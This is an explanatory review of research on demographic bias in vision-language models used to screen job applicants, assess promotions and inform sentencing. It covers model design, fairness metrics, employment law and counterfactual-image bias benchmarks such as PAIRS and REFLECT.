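# Demographic bias in vision-language models used for hiring, promotion and sentencing

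## Vision-language models, decisions about people and measures of bias

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs and read charts, but the same model can also be given a CV with a portrait and output a recommendation on whether to interview the applicant. A recruiter can do this by uploading the CV to a general-purpose chatbot, without building a hiring program. A manager can do the same with a staff record before a promotion round, and a court official could do it with a case file that contains a mugshot.

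Researchers have tested whether vision-language models' answers change with the race, gender or age of the person in the picture. They are looking for demographic bias, which is a systematic difference in a model's outputs between demographic groups that the facts relevant to the decision do not explain. They usually compare these models with text-only language models, which can infer an applicant's race or gender only from words, such as a first name or a women's sports club on the CV.

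### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models with a published design consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model, in that order. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common kind of encoder that cuts the picture into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers mix information between the squares, so that the vector for a patch of cheek also reflects the face around it.

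The language model cannot use these vectors directly. It processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector of a fixed length. The encoder's vectors usually have a different length and come from separate training, so a connector converts them into a form the language model can use. In LLaVA, an early open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix $W$ of trainable numbers. It computed $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the set of visual tokens passed to the language model. Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a small two-layer network instead. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this network also merges every two-by-two block of visual vectors into one token. With 16-pixel squares, a portrait of 512 by 512 pixels would start as 1,024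 vectors and reach the language model as 256 tokens.

The visual tokens and text tokens form one sequence, $Z$. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) writes the probability of the next output token $o_l$ as $p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z)$, where $o_{<l}$ are the tokens already written. The model produces its answer one token at a time from these probabilities. If the question is whether to interview an applicant, the probability of "yes" can depend on the 256 tokens of the portrait as well as on the tokens that describe ten years of experience, and nothing in this design excludes the face from the calculation.

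Builders have traditionally added vision to a finished language model, which Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call late fusion. For Qwen3-VL, the first stage trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, while the vision encoder and language model stayed frozen; the next stage trained all three together. Early fusion, which mixes images and text from the start, is becoming more common, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Gemini, Llama 4 and Kimi K2.5 as examples. The choice between them affects how researchers can test whether images make bias worse. They can compare a late-fusion model with the text-only model it was built from, although joint training has usually changed the language model since then. For an early-fusion model, which has no text-only predecessor, the closest comparison is the same model without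 the image.

### Pictures in hiring, promotion and sentencing

Whether a CV includes a photograph depends on the country. Fernández-Reino and Rovira (2024) write in *Do ethnic minorities have incentives to omit photographs from résumés?* that a professional-looking portrait is standard in Germany, even though employers are not allowed to ask for one. In Britain a photograph now looks unprofessional, which they trace to early anti-discrimination law. In a covert study that the British government commissioned in 1966, actors applied for real jobs, and 2.5% of the Black or Asian testers got a positive response, compared with 37.5% of the white testers. The result helped bring about the Race Relations Act of 1968, and photographs gradually went out of use.

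The University of Klagenfurt's *Tips for your application documents* gives Austrian applicants a rough guide to photographs: most HR managers in Austria expect one, employers in the Netherlands and most Nordic countries customarily do without, and applications to the UK, Ireland, Australia or the United States should leave it out. The Maryland Commission on Civil Rights' *Pre-Employment Inquiries (General)* tells employers not to ask applicants for a photograph. An experiment that attaches portraits to American CVs therefore tests an input that American employers are supposed to avoid, though it is ordinary in Germany and Austria.

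Besides race and gender, a portrait can show religious dress, attractiveness and weight, which Fernández-Reino and Rovira mention as further grounds on which an employer might discriminate. Photographs also don't affect all minority applicants in the same way. In their data, from applications to real vacancies between 2016 and 2018, Turkish women in the Netherlands did better with a photograph than without one, unless it showed a headscarf. In Germany, minority women with brown skin or a headscarf would have had reason to leave the picture out. For Moroccan and Turkish men, pictures made no detectable difference in either country. Models may not behave like Dutch or German employers, but these results are a reason not to assume that a picture always makes a biased screener more biased.

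Hiring models can also receive images of applicants from recorded video interviews and professional networking profiles. A video interview provides many images of the applicant's face, along with their clothes and living room. Clothing and setting can affect the hiring decision too. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) prompts one model to suggest changes to a candidate's clothing, accessories or setting without altering the person's identity, and another to act as a recruiter and choose which of two pictured candidates to hire. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of race or gender has to hold all these details constant.

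For promotion, the likely image sources are the staff photograph and the same profile picture. Images in criminal cases include mugshots, courtroom video and security camera footage. Security camera footage may show what a defendant did, which bears on guilt and on the sentence. A mugshot shows what someone looked like after an arrest, which seems irrelevant to sentencing.

### A lost job and a stereotyped description

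Biased answers can cause allocational harm, where the decision itself hurts someone, such as a qualified person who loses a job or a defendant who gets a longer sentence. They can also cause representational harm, where a model portrays members of a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), a benchmark of questions about real face photographs, covers both. One question states that a candidate has the experience and qualifications for a post and asks whether to invite the person to an interview. Answering "no" withholds an opportunity. Another asks whether the person shown, if employed in aviation, is more likely a pilot or a flight attendant. Neither answer harms anyone by itself, but a model that answers "pilot" for men and "flight attendant" for women is repeating a stereotype.

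A model's description of a person can influence a later decision about them, as when a recruiter has a model write a short note on each candidate and a colleague shortlists from the notes. A study that counts only yes-or-no answers will miss the wording of the notes, while studying the wording alone does not show how many interviews candidates would lose because of it.

### Rates, gaps and ratios

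For decisions, the basic quantity is the adverse outcome rate, the share of a group's members who receive the unfavourable answer, such as "do not interview" or "suspect". For a group $g$,

$$r_g = \frac{N_{\text{adverse},g}}{N_g}.$$

The parity gap is the largest difference in this rate between any two groups, in percentage points. The selection ratio is based on favourable decisions and is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. US guidelines for employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule.

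In an invented example, a model screens 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, all equally qualified, and selects 60 from A and 40 from B. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the selection ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which is below four-fifths. The adverse outcome rates are 70% and 80%, a parity gap of 10 percentage points.

Now suppose that a model is given photographs of people from the same groups and labels 1% of A and 4% of B as suspects. Members of B are four times as likely to be labeled, but the parity gap is only 3 points, compared with 10 in the earlier example. The model also passes the four-fifths rule, because 99% of A and 96% of B avoid the label, and 96/99 is 0.97, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

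| Invented case | Adverse rate, A | Adverse rate, B | Parity gap | Selection ratio | B's risk relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 0.67 | 1.1 times |
| "Suspect" label, rare | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 0.97 | 4 times |
| "Suspect" label, nearly universal | 98% | 98% | 0 points | 1.00 | equal |

Real results can look like the middle row. On hiring questions, Khazaie and colleagues found that the model Qwen2.5-VL gave the unfavourable answer for 0.8% of women and 3.5% of men, a gap of 2.7 percentage points and a ratio of more than four to one.

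In the bottom row, every comparison gives a perfect score, even though the model labels almost everyone a suspect based only on their face. This is an unwarranted inference, an answer about character, skill or guilt that the picture cannot support. The model should refuse to answer, which includes choosing "cannot tell" where the question offers it. Because a gap or ratio can hide such inferences, it should be reported with the underlying rates.

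Two further cautions concern chance. With ten applicants in each group, three selections from A and two from B also give a ratio of 0.67, and one more selection from B would bring it to 1. And because the parity gap is the largest of all the pairwise differences, it tends to grow with the number of groups. Five racial groups make ten pairs and two genders make one, so a race gap somewhat larger than the gender gap may mean very little. (Scores out of ten and sentences in months are not yes-or-no outcomes at all, and there the natural comparison is between group averages.)

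The shortlisting case also assumed equal qualifications across groups, which may not hold in real applicant pools. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, distinguish two standards that can conflict when qualifications differ between groups. Demographic parity requires an outcome to occur at the same rate in every group, which means a parity gap of zero. Counterfactual fairness requires that the answer about an individual stay the same if that individual had belonged to another group.

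Suppose a model selects only on years of experience, and group B has fewer years on average than group A. Swapping the face on a CV changes nothing, so a face-swap test detects no bias, but the model selects the two groups at different rates and so violates demographic parity. Conversely, a model that turns women away from engineering posts and men away from nursing posts may select both at the same overall rate, which satisfies demographic parity, even though its decisions change when a man's face replaces a woman's. Parraga and colleagues write that no real application can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so a finding of "bias" or "no bias" means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

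### Disparate impact and business necessity

In American employment law, the disparate impact doctrine can make a neutral-looking practice unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. As Yu, Park and Moon (2026) summarise in *PopResume*, the plaintiff first shows a disparity in outcomes, commonly with the four-fifths rule. The employer can then raise the business-necessity defence by showing that the disparity comes from criteria the job requires.

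A ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. A haulage firm that requires a driving licence may reject more of one group than another and stay within the law. A firm whose software marks down certain postcodes will struggle to show that they are relevant to the work, and postcodes can be a proxy for ethnicity. Yu and colleagues base their test of CV screeners on this distinction, separating effects that operate through education and experience from those that operate through name and address. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Few employers could justify screening applicants by portrait on that basis.

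In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) declared the EEOC's reading of the doctrine unconstitutional, including the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The EEOC moved to rescind the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be exposed to claims, because liability does not depend on the guidelines. The rule's 0.8 threshold remains a convenient benchmark for researchers, though it never had legal force in sentencing because the guidelines concern employment.

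### What the demographic labels record

All of these rates require sorting people into groups, and people in photographs seldom choose their own group. Image datasets usually record perceived race and gender, which an annotator or a program judges from the face. UTKFace, the dataset FairLens uses, has two genders and five racial groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Other". It has no category for non-binary people and no separate category for people of mixed descent. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge the binary gender labels and the diversity within "Other" as limitations.

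The age bands are also narrower than their names suggest. The benchmark includes only faces aged 25 to 65, so its "senior" group covers people from 60 to 65. This group has 110 of the 1,505 pictures, an average of eleven for each combination of two genders and five racial groups, which is too few to say much about, for instance, older Black women.

A perceived demographic label is appropriate for some purposes, because a model that receives only a portrait cannot see how the person identifies. But such a label can be too coarse. In Fernández-Reino and Rovira's data, employers treated Turkish women differently depending on whether the photograph showed a headscarf, although the women all had the same ethnic label. With synthetic portraits, the label is often just the prompt that the researcher gave the image generator. Unless someone checks the images, a result reported for "Black applicants"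 may be based on faces that viewers would not perceive as Black.

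## Where the bias arises inside the models

Demographic bias could enter a vision-language model through its captioned training images, its image encoder, its language model, or the training that joins the two.

### Captioned images from the web

Image encoders learn from hundreds of millions of pictures and captions that developers collect from the web. LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in it. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. They labelled 28% as White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. They found no clear racial cue for more than half of the people.

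The researchers then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. Compared with the collection as a whole, men's share of the people in the matching pictures was 57% higher, Black people's was 51% higher and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, while the White and East Asian shares were both 22% lower. These figures don't count people portrayed as criminals, because a word search doesn't distinguish a suspect from a victim or a police officer. But training has the same limitation, because a caption describes the whole picture and not each person in it.

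Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, analysed 79,902 faces from the larger successor to this collection. Women were over-represented among younger adults and men among older adults, so a model trained on these pictures gets fewer examples of older women. Angry expressions were more common among men and happy expressions among women. The emotion classifier could account for some of that difference, since it was right on only 66% of its own test images.

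To test whether such imbalances carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues compared the gender balance of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", in the data with the gender associations of a model trained on that data. A straight-line fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories, depending on the test pictures. This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't mean that balanced data would remove the same percentage of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared with people who were not White.

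### How CLIP scores a face

The model in that comparison was a version of CLIP, an OpenAI design. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and described its training on 400 million image-text pairs. One encoder turns a picture into a vector, and another does the same for a caption, producing a vector of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of a matching picture and caption point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. Papers often class CLIP as a vision-language model, but it outputs similarity scores and cannot write an answer. It matters for hiring and sentencing because developers reuse its image encoder in models that can write answers, including LLaVA.

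To classify a face, a user supplies a list of phrases. CLIP computes the cosine of the angle between the face's vector and each phrase's vector, and the phrase with the highest score becomes the label. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, give a simple formula for testing whether a phrase $s$ is closer to men's faces or women's:

$$b(s)=\bar{c}_{\text{men}}(s)-\bar{c}_{\text{women}}(s).$$

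Here $\bar{c}_{\text{men}}(s)$ is the average cosine between the phrase's vector and the vectors of the men's faces, and $\bar{c}_{\text{women}}(s)$ is the same average for the women's faces. If "chief executive" had an average similarity of 0.24 to the men's faces and 0.21 to the women's (invented numbers), the bias would be +0.03. That could change who comes first in an image search, but the score does not measure how often.

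### Harmful labels

Early tests had CLIP label pictures of people from lists that included criminal and dehumanising labels. In *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), the model gave a crime-related label such as "thief" to 16.5% of pictures of men and 9.8% of pictures of women, and a non-human label such as "gorilla" to 4.9% of all pictures. Both kinds of error fell sharply for people under 20 when the researchers added "child" to the list. CLIP had to choose a label from the list, so the error rates depended partly on which labels the researchers offered.

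*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that a search for "terrorist" returned mostly Middle Eastern men, and that the same stereotypes appeared in a dataset used to train some CLIP models. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that the share of Black women's faces with "criminal" as the top label rose from 21.2% to 41.3% when the training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs.

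*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the often-repeated finding that these models are four to seven times as likely to classify darker-skinned people harmfully as lighter-skinned people. The researchers cropped faces from videos of 5,567 people in seven countries and had models choose labels for them from about a thousand everyday object and animal names, plus "people" and "face". The harmful labels were eighteen primates, "pig" and "cockroach", and a face counted as harmfully classified if most of its top five labels were harmful.

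On average this happened to 72.9% of people with the darkest skin type and 21.6% of those with the lightest, a ratio of 3.4. For BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%, a ratio of 6.6. BLIP-2 had a worse ratio than the average but a smaller gap, 38 percentage points compared with 51. One CLIP model mislabelled more women (57.5%) than men (27.5%), while BLIP-2 mislabelled more men (45.7%) than women (33.6%).

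The shortage of human labels probably explains why the rates are so high, but not why they differ by skin tone. The study is best read as evidence that encoders can represent faces differently by skin tone. Because nobody would screen applicants with this list, it does not directly show how many interviews anyone would lose.

### Word associations and joint training

The language model learns associations from text, and these can override what a picture shows. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, using a task unrelated to demographic bias. In one example, the model must complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The words alone suggest volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

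The researchers also asked simple questions about each picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer. Even when a model answered all of these correctly, it sometimes filled in the wrong word. In the cases where the worst-affected model answered every question correctly, its accuracy at filling in the word was 97.7% when the text favoured the wrong word less strongly and 89.9% when the text favoured it very strongly. The other four models' accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. A job title might outweigh a photograph in the same way, but these effects are fairly small, and Fang and colleagues found them harder to observe in stronger models.

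Training on images and text together can also change the word associations themselves. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, compared BERT, a text-only language model that predicts missing words, with VL-BERT, a version trained on pictures as well. For an object $E$ and a gender $g$ they computed

$$S(E,g)=\ln\frac{P(E\mid g)}{P(E\mid g_N)},$$

where $g_N$ is a neutral baseline, such as "person" in place of "man". A positive score means that mentioning or showing the gender makes the object's name more likely.

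Srinivasan and Bisk used twelve pictures for each of six objects, half with men and half with women. VL-BERT gave "purse" and "apron" a higher probability when a woman held or wore the item, and "briefcase" and "beer" a higher probability when a man did. In some pictures, the stereotype influenced the model's prediction more than the object in plain view did. They conclude that VL-BERT often reinforced a stereotype instead of describing the scene, but they support this with examples and averages and do not report how many pictures it happened in.

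The researchers then removed the pictures and compared VL-BERT with BERT on 40 stereotyped objects. Most associations had shifted towards men after joint training on images and text. "Cat", for instance, was still associated with women, but less strongly than in BERT. VL-BERT is small and old by current standards, but the result shows why removing the photograph from a vision-language model does not make it behave like its text-only predecessor.

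### Image and text pathways

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular component of a model. Researchers change an input, or only the component's internal state, and measure the change in the output. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a list of names. The paper's bias score is the difference between pictures of men and pictures of women in how often GLIP detects an object that isn't there, added up over all objects. GLIP falsely detected furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men.

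Researchers studying the vision-language model GLIP removed gender from the image by masking the pixels that showed people, and from the text by replacing "man" or "woman" with "person". They also made equivalent changes only inside the fusion layers, where GLIP combines image and text information.

| Gender information removed from | Fall in bias score, MSCOCO photographs | Fall in bias score, PASCAL-SENTENCE photographs |
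|---|---|---|
| Image input | 32.57% | 12.98% |
| Text input | 15.48% | 5.64% |
| Image features in the fusion layers | 18.13% | 10.80% |
| Text features in the fusion layers | 13.18% | 0.53% |

Image information at the input affected bias about twice as much as text did. Changing both reduced bias more than changing either alone, but by less than the sum of the two separate reductions, so the two pathways partly overlap.

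I would not assume the two-to-one split holds in hiring. GLIP's text input was a bare list of object names, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a CV may contain two pages of text and one small portrait. Masking a person also removes clothing and posture. About two-thirds of the MSCOCO score remained after masking, perhaps because the photographs show men and women in different places, which the score does not correct for.

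### Suppressed female representations

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, examined the internals of four small open models (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5). For each of 15 occupations, they generated 60 pictures of workers with the face hidden or turned away, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender.

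Three of the four models almost always gave gender-neutral descriptions when asked what the person was doing. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male. When the researchers required the models to guess the person's gender, all four answered "male" for most occupations, including several in which most American workers are women.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | "Male", Qwen2-VL | "Male", Qwen2.5-VL | "Male", LLaVA | "Male", InternVL |
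|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

To compare these answers with the models' internal states, the researchers built a measure called the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS). A language model changes each visual token's vector at every layer. LALS projects that vector into the space of the model's text vectors and finds the 20 nearest words from a balanced list of male and female terms. Each female term counts as +1 and each male term as −1, and the score is their average. A token with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores (14 − 6)/20, or +0.4. A picture's score is the average for the 5% of its tokens with the strongest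 leaning. Pictures without people scored close to zero, and shuffling the gender labels on the words removed 98% of the signal.

For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female throughout, though less strongly near the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, then fell sharply in the final ones, sometimes crossing to the male side. This mismatch gives the paper its title. No occupation showed the reverse, a male-leaning internal score with mostly female answers.

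Clothing colour also changed the internal score. With pose and scene held constant, a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue scrubs. This test measured the internal score, not the final answer, but it suggests that two portraits of the same applicant could produce different gender signals if the shirt colour differed.

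Two interventions on Qwen2-VL tested whether the middle-layer signal affects the answer. Removing a gender direction from the visual tokens at layer 16 cut "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30% and left those for firefighters at zero. Adding a female direction at the middle layers raised "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The percentages are rough because each occupation had only 20 or 30 pictures, but the signal clearly can influence the output.

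The explanation for the late decline is less certain. The decline also appeared, more mildly, in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, so that tuning did not create it. When the researchers supplied only the name of a female-stereotyped occupation, the female signal grew in the late layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer that the associations originate in the image encoder, but the test does not establish this, because the decline happens in the language model's layers. The scores also depend on a projection, and the researchers did not directly test how it affects the layer-by-layer pattern. An image generator might also give faceless workers a male build by default, and the check against real photographs covered only construction workers and a mixed set of nurses and doctors, with ten pictures per condition.

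### From an internal association to a decision

A model can have an internal association that is able to change its decisions and still not produce different outcomes for different groups. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, demonstrated this in text-only language models. They derived a "competence" direction from the difference between a model's internal states for expert and novice statements. They then gave three models 111 CVs for an IT job under names that signalled different races and genders.

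Pushing the internal state away from competence cut the hiring rate of Gemma-2-9B from 78.4% to 52.7%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without intervention, internal competence scores differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The natural differences in scores may have been too small to turn a "yes" into a "no", especially in Llama-3-8B, which accepted 95% of applicants. In that model, rejected candidates often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, so an internal measure that looks plausible may not track what drives the decision.

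Internal associations matter more directly when software ranks people by their image vectors, without using written answers from the model. In a preliminary test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues, 70% to 80% of the nearest matches for faceless images of florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women, even though the models often guessed male when forced to choose a gender for these occupations. However, the reference pictures showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the matches may partly reflect the setting.

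For sentencing, the closest evidence here is that both training data and CLIP associate crime-related words with Black or Middle Eastern faces. This is a good reason to test models on mugshots, but it does not show that they would recommend longer sentences for people in these groups. A sentencing prompt also contains the charge and the criminal record, which could outweigh the face. Measuring the face's effect requires changing only the face in otherwise identical files.

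## Experiments that change only the person's appearance

Photographs of people of different races or genders usually differ in other ways too, such as clothing, objects and setting. If a model answers differently about a photograph of a woman and one of a man, it may be responding to the kitchen behind her or the tie he is wearing, a problem called visual confounding. Counterfactual images are meant to solve this problem. They are versions of one picture that differ only in the person's apparent race, gender or another chosen trait.

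### Clues outside the person

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, measured the confounding in four collections of real photographs that researchers often use to test for gender bias. They reduced each photograph to one kind of information and trained a classifier to guess the person's gender from that information alone. The collections had equal numbers of men and women, so random guesses would be right half the time.

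| Information the classifier received | Correct guesses, range over four collections |
|---|---|
| List of objects in the picture, including clothes such as skirts | 71–81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58–66% |
| Colours, at a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels | 56–68% |
| Lighting | 50–60% |

The researchers then tested whether these clues affect bias scores. They asked six vision-language models questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?" and subtracted the percentage of "yes" answers for women from the percentage for men. They repeated the questions after blurring the background, blacking out some objects, shifting the colours or changing the brightness. People could recognise gender in the altered pictures as before.

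On one image collection, lightly blurring the background changed the bias score of the model mPLUG-Owl3 by 175%, but LLaVA-1.5's by only 6%. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20% on average. Brightness reveals little about gender, and changing it mostly moved scores by less than 10%.

These percentages are relative to the original gap, which could be as small as half a percentage point. If "yes" answers favoured men by 1 point, a 175% change would be only 1.75 points, though that could reverse the gap or nearly triple it. The effect on rankings is more worrying for anyone choosing a model. On one collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the researchers hid objects. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with its sensitivity to such changes.

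### Parallel pictures and crime scenes

Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to remove the confounding with synthetic pictures. They used the image generator Midjourney to make PAIRS, a set of 50 scenes, each in four closely matched versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Many of the scenes are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and a person opening a window could be the homeowner or a burglar.

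Researchers tested four open models from 2023. In 20 workplace scenes, all four models chose the male-dominated occupation significantly more often for men than for women. They tended to label men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses.

Another 20 scenes showed everyday activities, and the researchers asked about the person's social status. Three of the four models gave white people higher status, and the difference was significant for two. The results depended on the wording of the question. All four models were more likely to say that white people lived in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city, but questions about education and about who was the boss produced small, mixed differences.

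The last ten scenes could involve a crime. When asked directly whether the person was, for example, a home owner or a burglar, none of the models showed a significant difference between Black and white people. Each model gave only 60 answers per racial group, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

Fraser and Kiritchenko then had the models describe the same scenes, write stories about them and speak as the person shown. They looked for words that a model used unusually often for one version of a scene. In three of the ten scenes they found clear bias against Black men or Black women. In one of these, which showed a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime or prison. Three did so for the white man, two for the Black woman and none for the white woman. One model wrote that the white woman's suit made her feel like "a hard worker and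 professional".

In a courtroom scene, two models sometimes associated Black men with criminality and two did so for Black women, but none did for white people. In pictures of Black people with a baseball bat or a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl described a gun that wasn't there. But for the ski mask scene, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal.

Each of these comparisons uses only one picture per group. Eighteen texts about a picture show a good deal about how a model describes it, but an incidental detail such as the facial expression could have contributed to the results. Even so, the written answers revealed bias that the direct questions about crime had not.

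### Fifty-seven million responses

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used the same approach on a much larger scale, with about 171,000 synthetic pictures of people at work. Each set of pictures showed the same scene with different combinations of race, gender and physical characteristics (young, old, skinny, obese or tattooed). The researchers collected more than 57 million responses from five open models and a smaller sample from GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model.

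They scored the texts with Perspective, an automatic tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic. For each set of pictures $c$, they subtracted the lowest score from the highest:

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c=\max_{a}\,t_{c,a}-\min_{a}\,t_{c,a},$$

where $t_{c,a}$ is the toxicity of the text about the picture of group $a$. When the researchers asked for five keywords describing the person's characteristics, LLaVA-7b had an average gap of 0.15 across combinations of race and gender. In the worst tenth of sets, the gap was 0.28 or more.

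Like the parity gap, this is the largest difference between any two groups, so even an unbiased model would score above zero by chance. The groups that received the most toxic text are more informative. In the sets with the largest gaps, Black men and women, two of the twelve groups, accounted for 40% to 50% of the most toxic texts. In the sets that varied gender and physical characteristics, obese people, who made up two of the ten groups, accounted for 60% to 80%.

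Howard and colleagues also asked the models to rate each person's job performance and desirability as a candidate from the picture alone, and in most cases found no meaningful differences between groups. The exception was again body type, which an audit limited to race and gender would have missed. The models tended to rate obese people lower on performance, competence, warmth and the first impression they would make in an interview.

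GPT-4o produced less toxic text than the open models, partly because it refused more requests about some groups. It refused 4% to 6% of the keyword requests about obese people, roughly five times its rate for the other groups in those sets. A recruiter who relied on it would more often get no answer about obese applicants.

The researchers also ran the open models on 4,934 real photographs to check whether synthetic pictures had caused the results. Every model again produced its most toxic text about Black people. But these photographs were not in matched sets, so clothing and background could have contributed.

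They also compared the vision-language models with their underlying text-only language models. Instead of a picture, each text-only model received a sentence naming the person's group and occupation. Toxicity gaps in the two kinds of model were correlated, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.77. The average gap was larger in the vision-language model in ten of fifteen comparisons and smaller in three. This is some evidence that images add to the language model's bias. However, the prompts differed as well as the models, and a sentence that names someone's race draws attention to it in a way that a photograph does not.

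### Changing the face in real photographs

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs instead of generating whole scenes. They selected 48 photographs, eight for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). They then used a Google image editor to produce ten versions of each, covering five racial groups and two genders. They instructed it to change the face but preserve the clothing, pose, background, lighting, expression and approximate age. The resulting 480 pictures form the FOCUS dataset, on which the researchers built REFLECT, a benchmark of three tasks.

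A model saw two versions of the same photograph, differing only in the person's appearance. It had to pick who appeared to have the higher income, who appeared to have more education, or whom it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, which the researchers call perceived safety. Each of the 48 photographs had ten versions, which make 45 pairs, so there were 2,160 pairs per question.

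The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so that a model could not get a consistent result by always picking the first picture. They discarded 19.2% of comparisons. Most of these were refusals, and in about one in eight the model changed its choice when the order changed. They discarded 35% of the comparisons about perceived safety.

They summarised the remaining answers with a polarization score. If $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in which the model picked group $i$ over group $j$, then

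$$\text{Pol}=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\left|w_{ij}-0.5\right|.$$

A score of 0 means the model picked the two groups within each pair equally often, and 0.5 means it always picked the same group within each pair. Chen and colleagues also counted the pairs in which the model picked one group more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Income: score | Income: lopsided pairs | Education: score | Education: lopsided pairs | Perceived safety: score | Perceived safety: lopsided pairs |
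|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.434 | 79% | 0.423 | 74% | 0.176 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.418 | 71% | 0.393 | 68% | 0.221 | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.391 | 63% | 0.180 | 1% | 0.260 | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0.380 | 59% | 0.246 | 16% | 0.290 | 28% |

Gemini's income score of 0.434 means it picked the favoured group in about 93% of comparisons on average. The models tended to pick men for income and women for perceived safety. For education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to pick men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed. Black women often lost the income comparison to nearly every other group, and white men often won it.

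These differences are very large, but the prompt included an instruction to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned that Americans associate white men with money would be following that instruction if it picked the white man. The task therefore measures whether a model has learned a stereotype and will repeat it on request, not whether it would use the stereotype to decide whom to hire.

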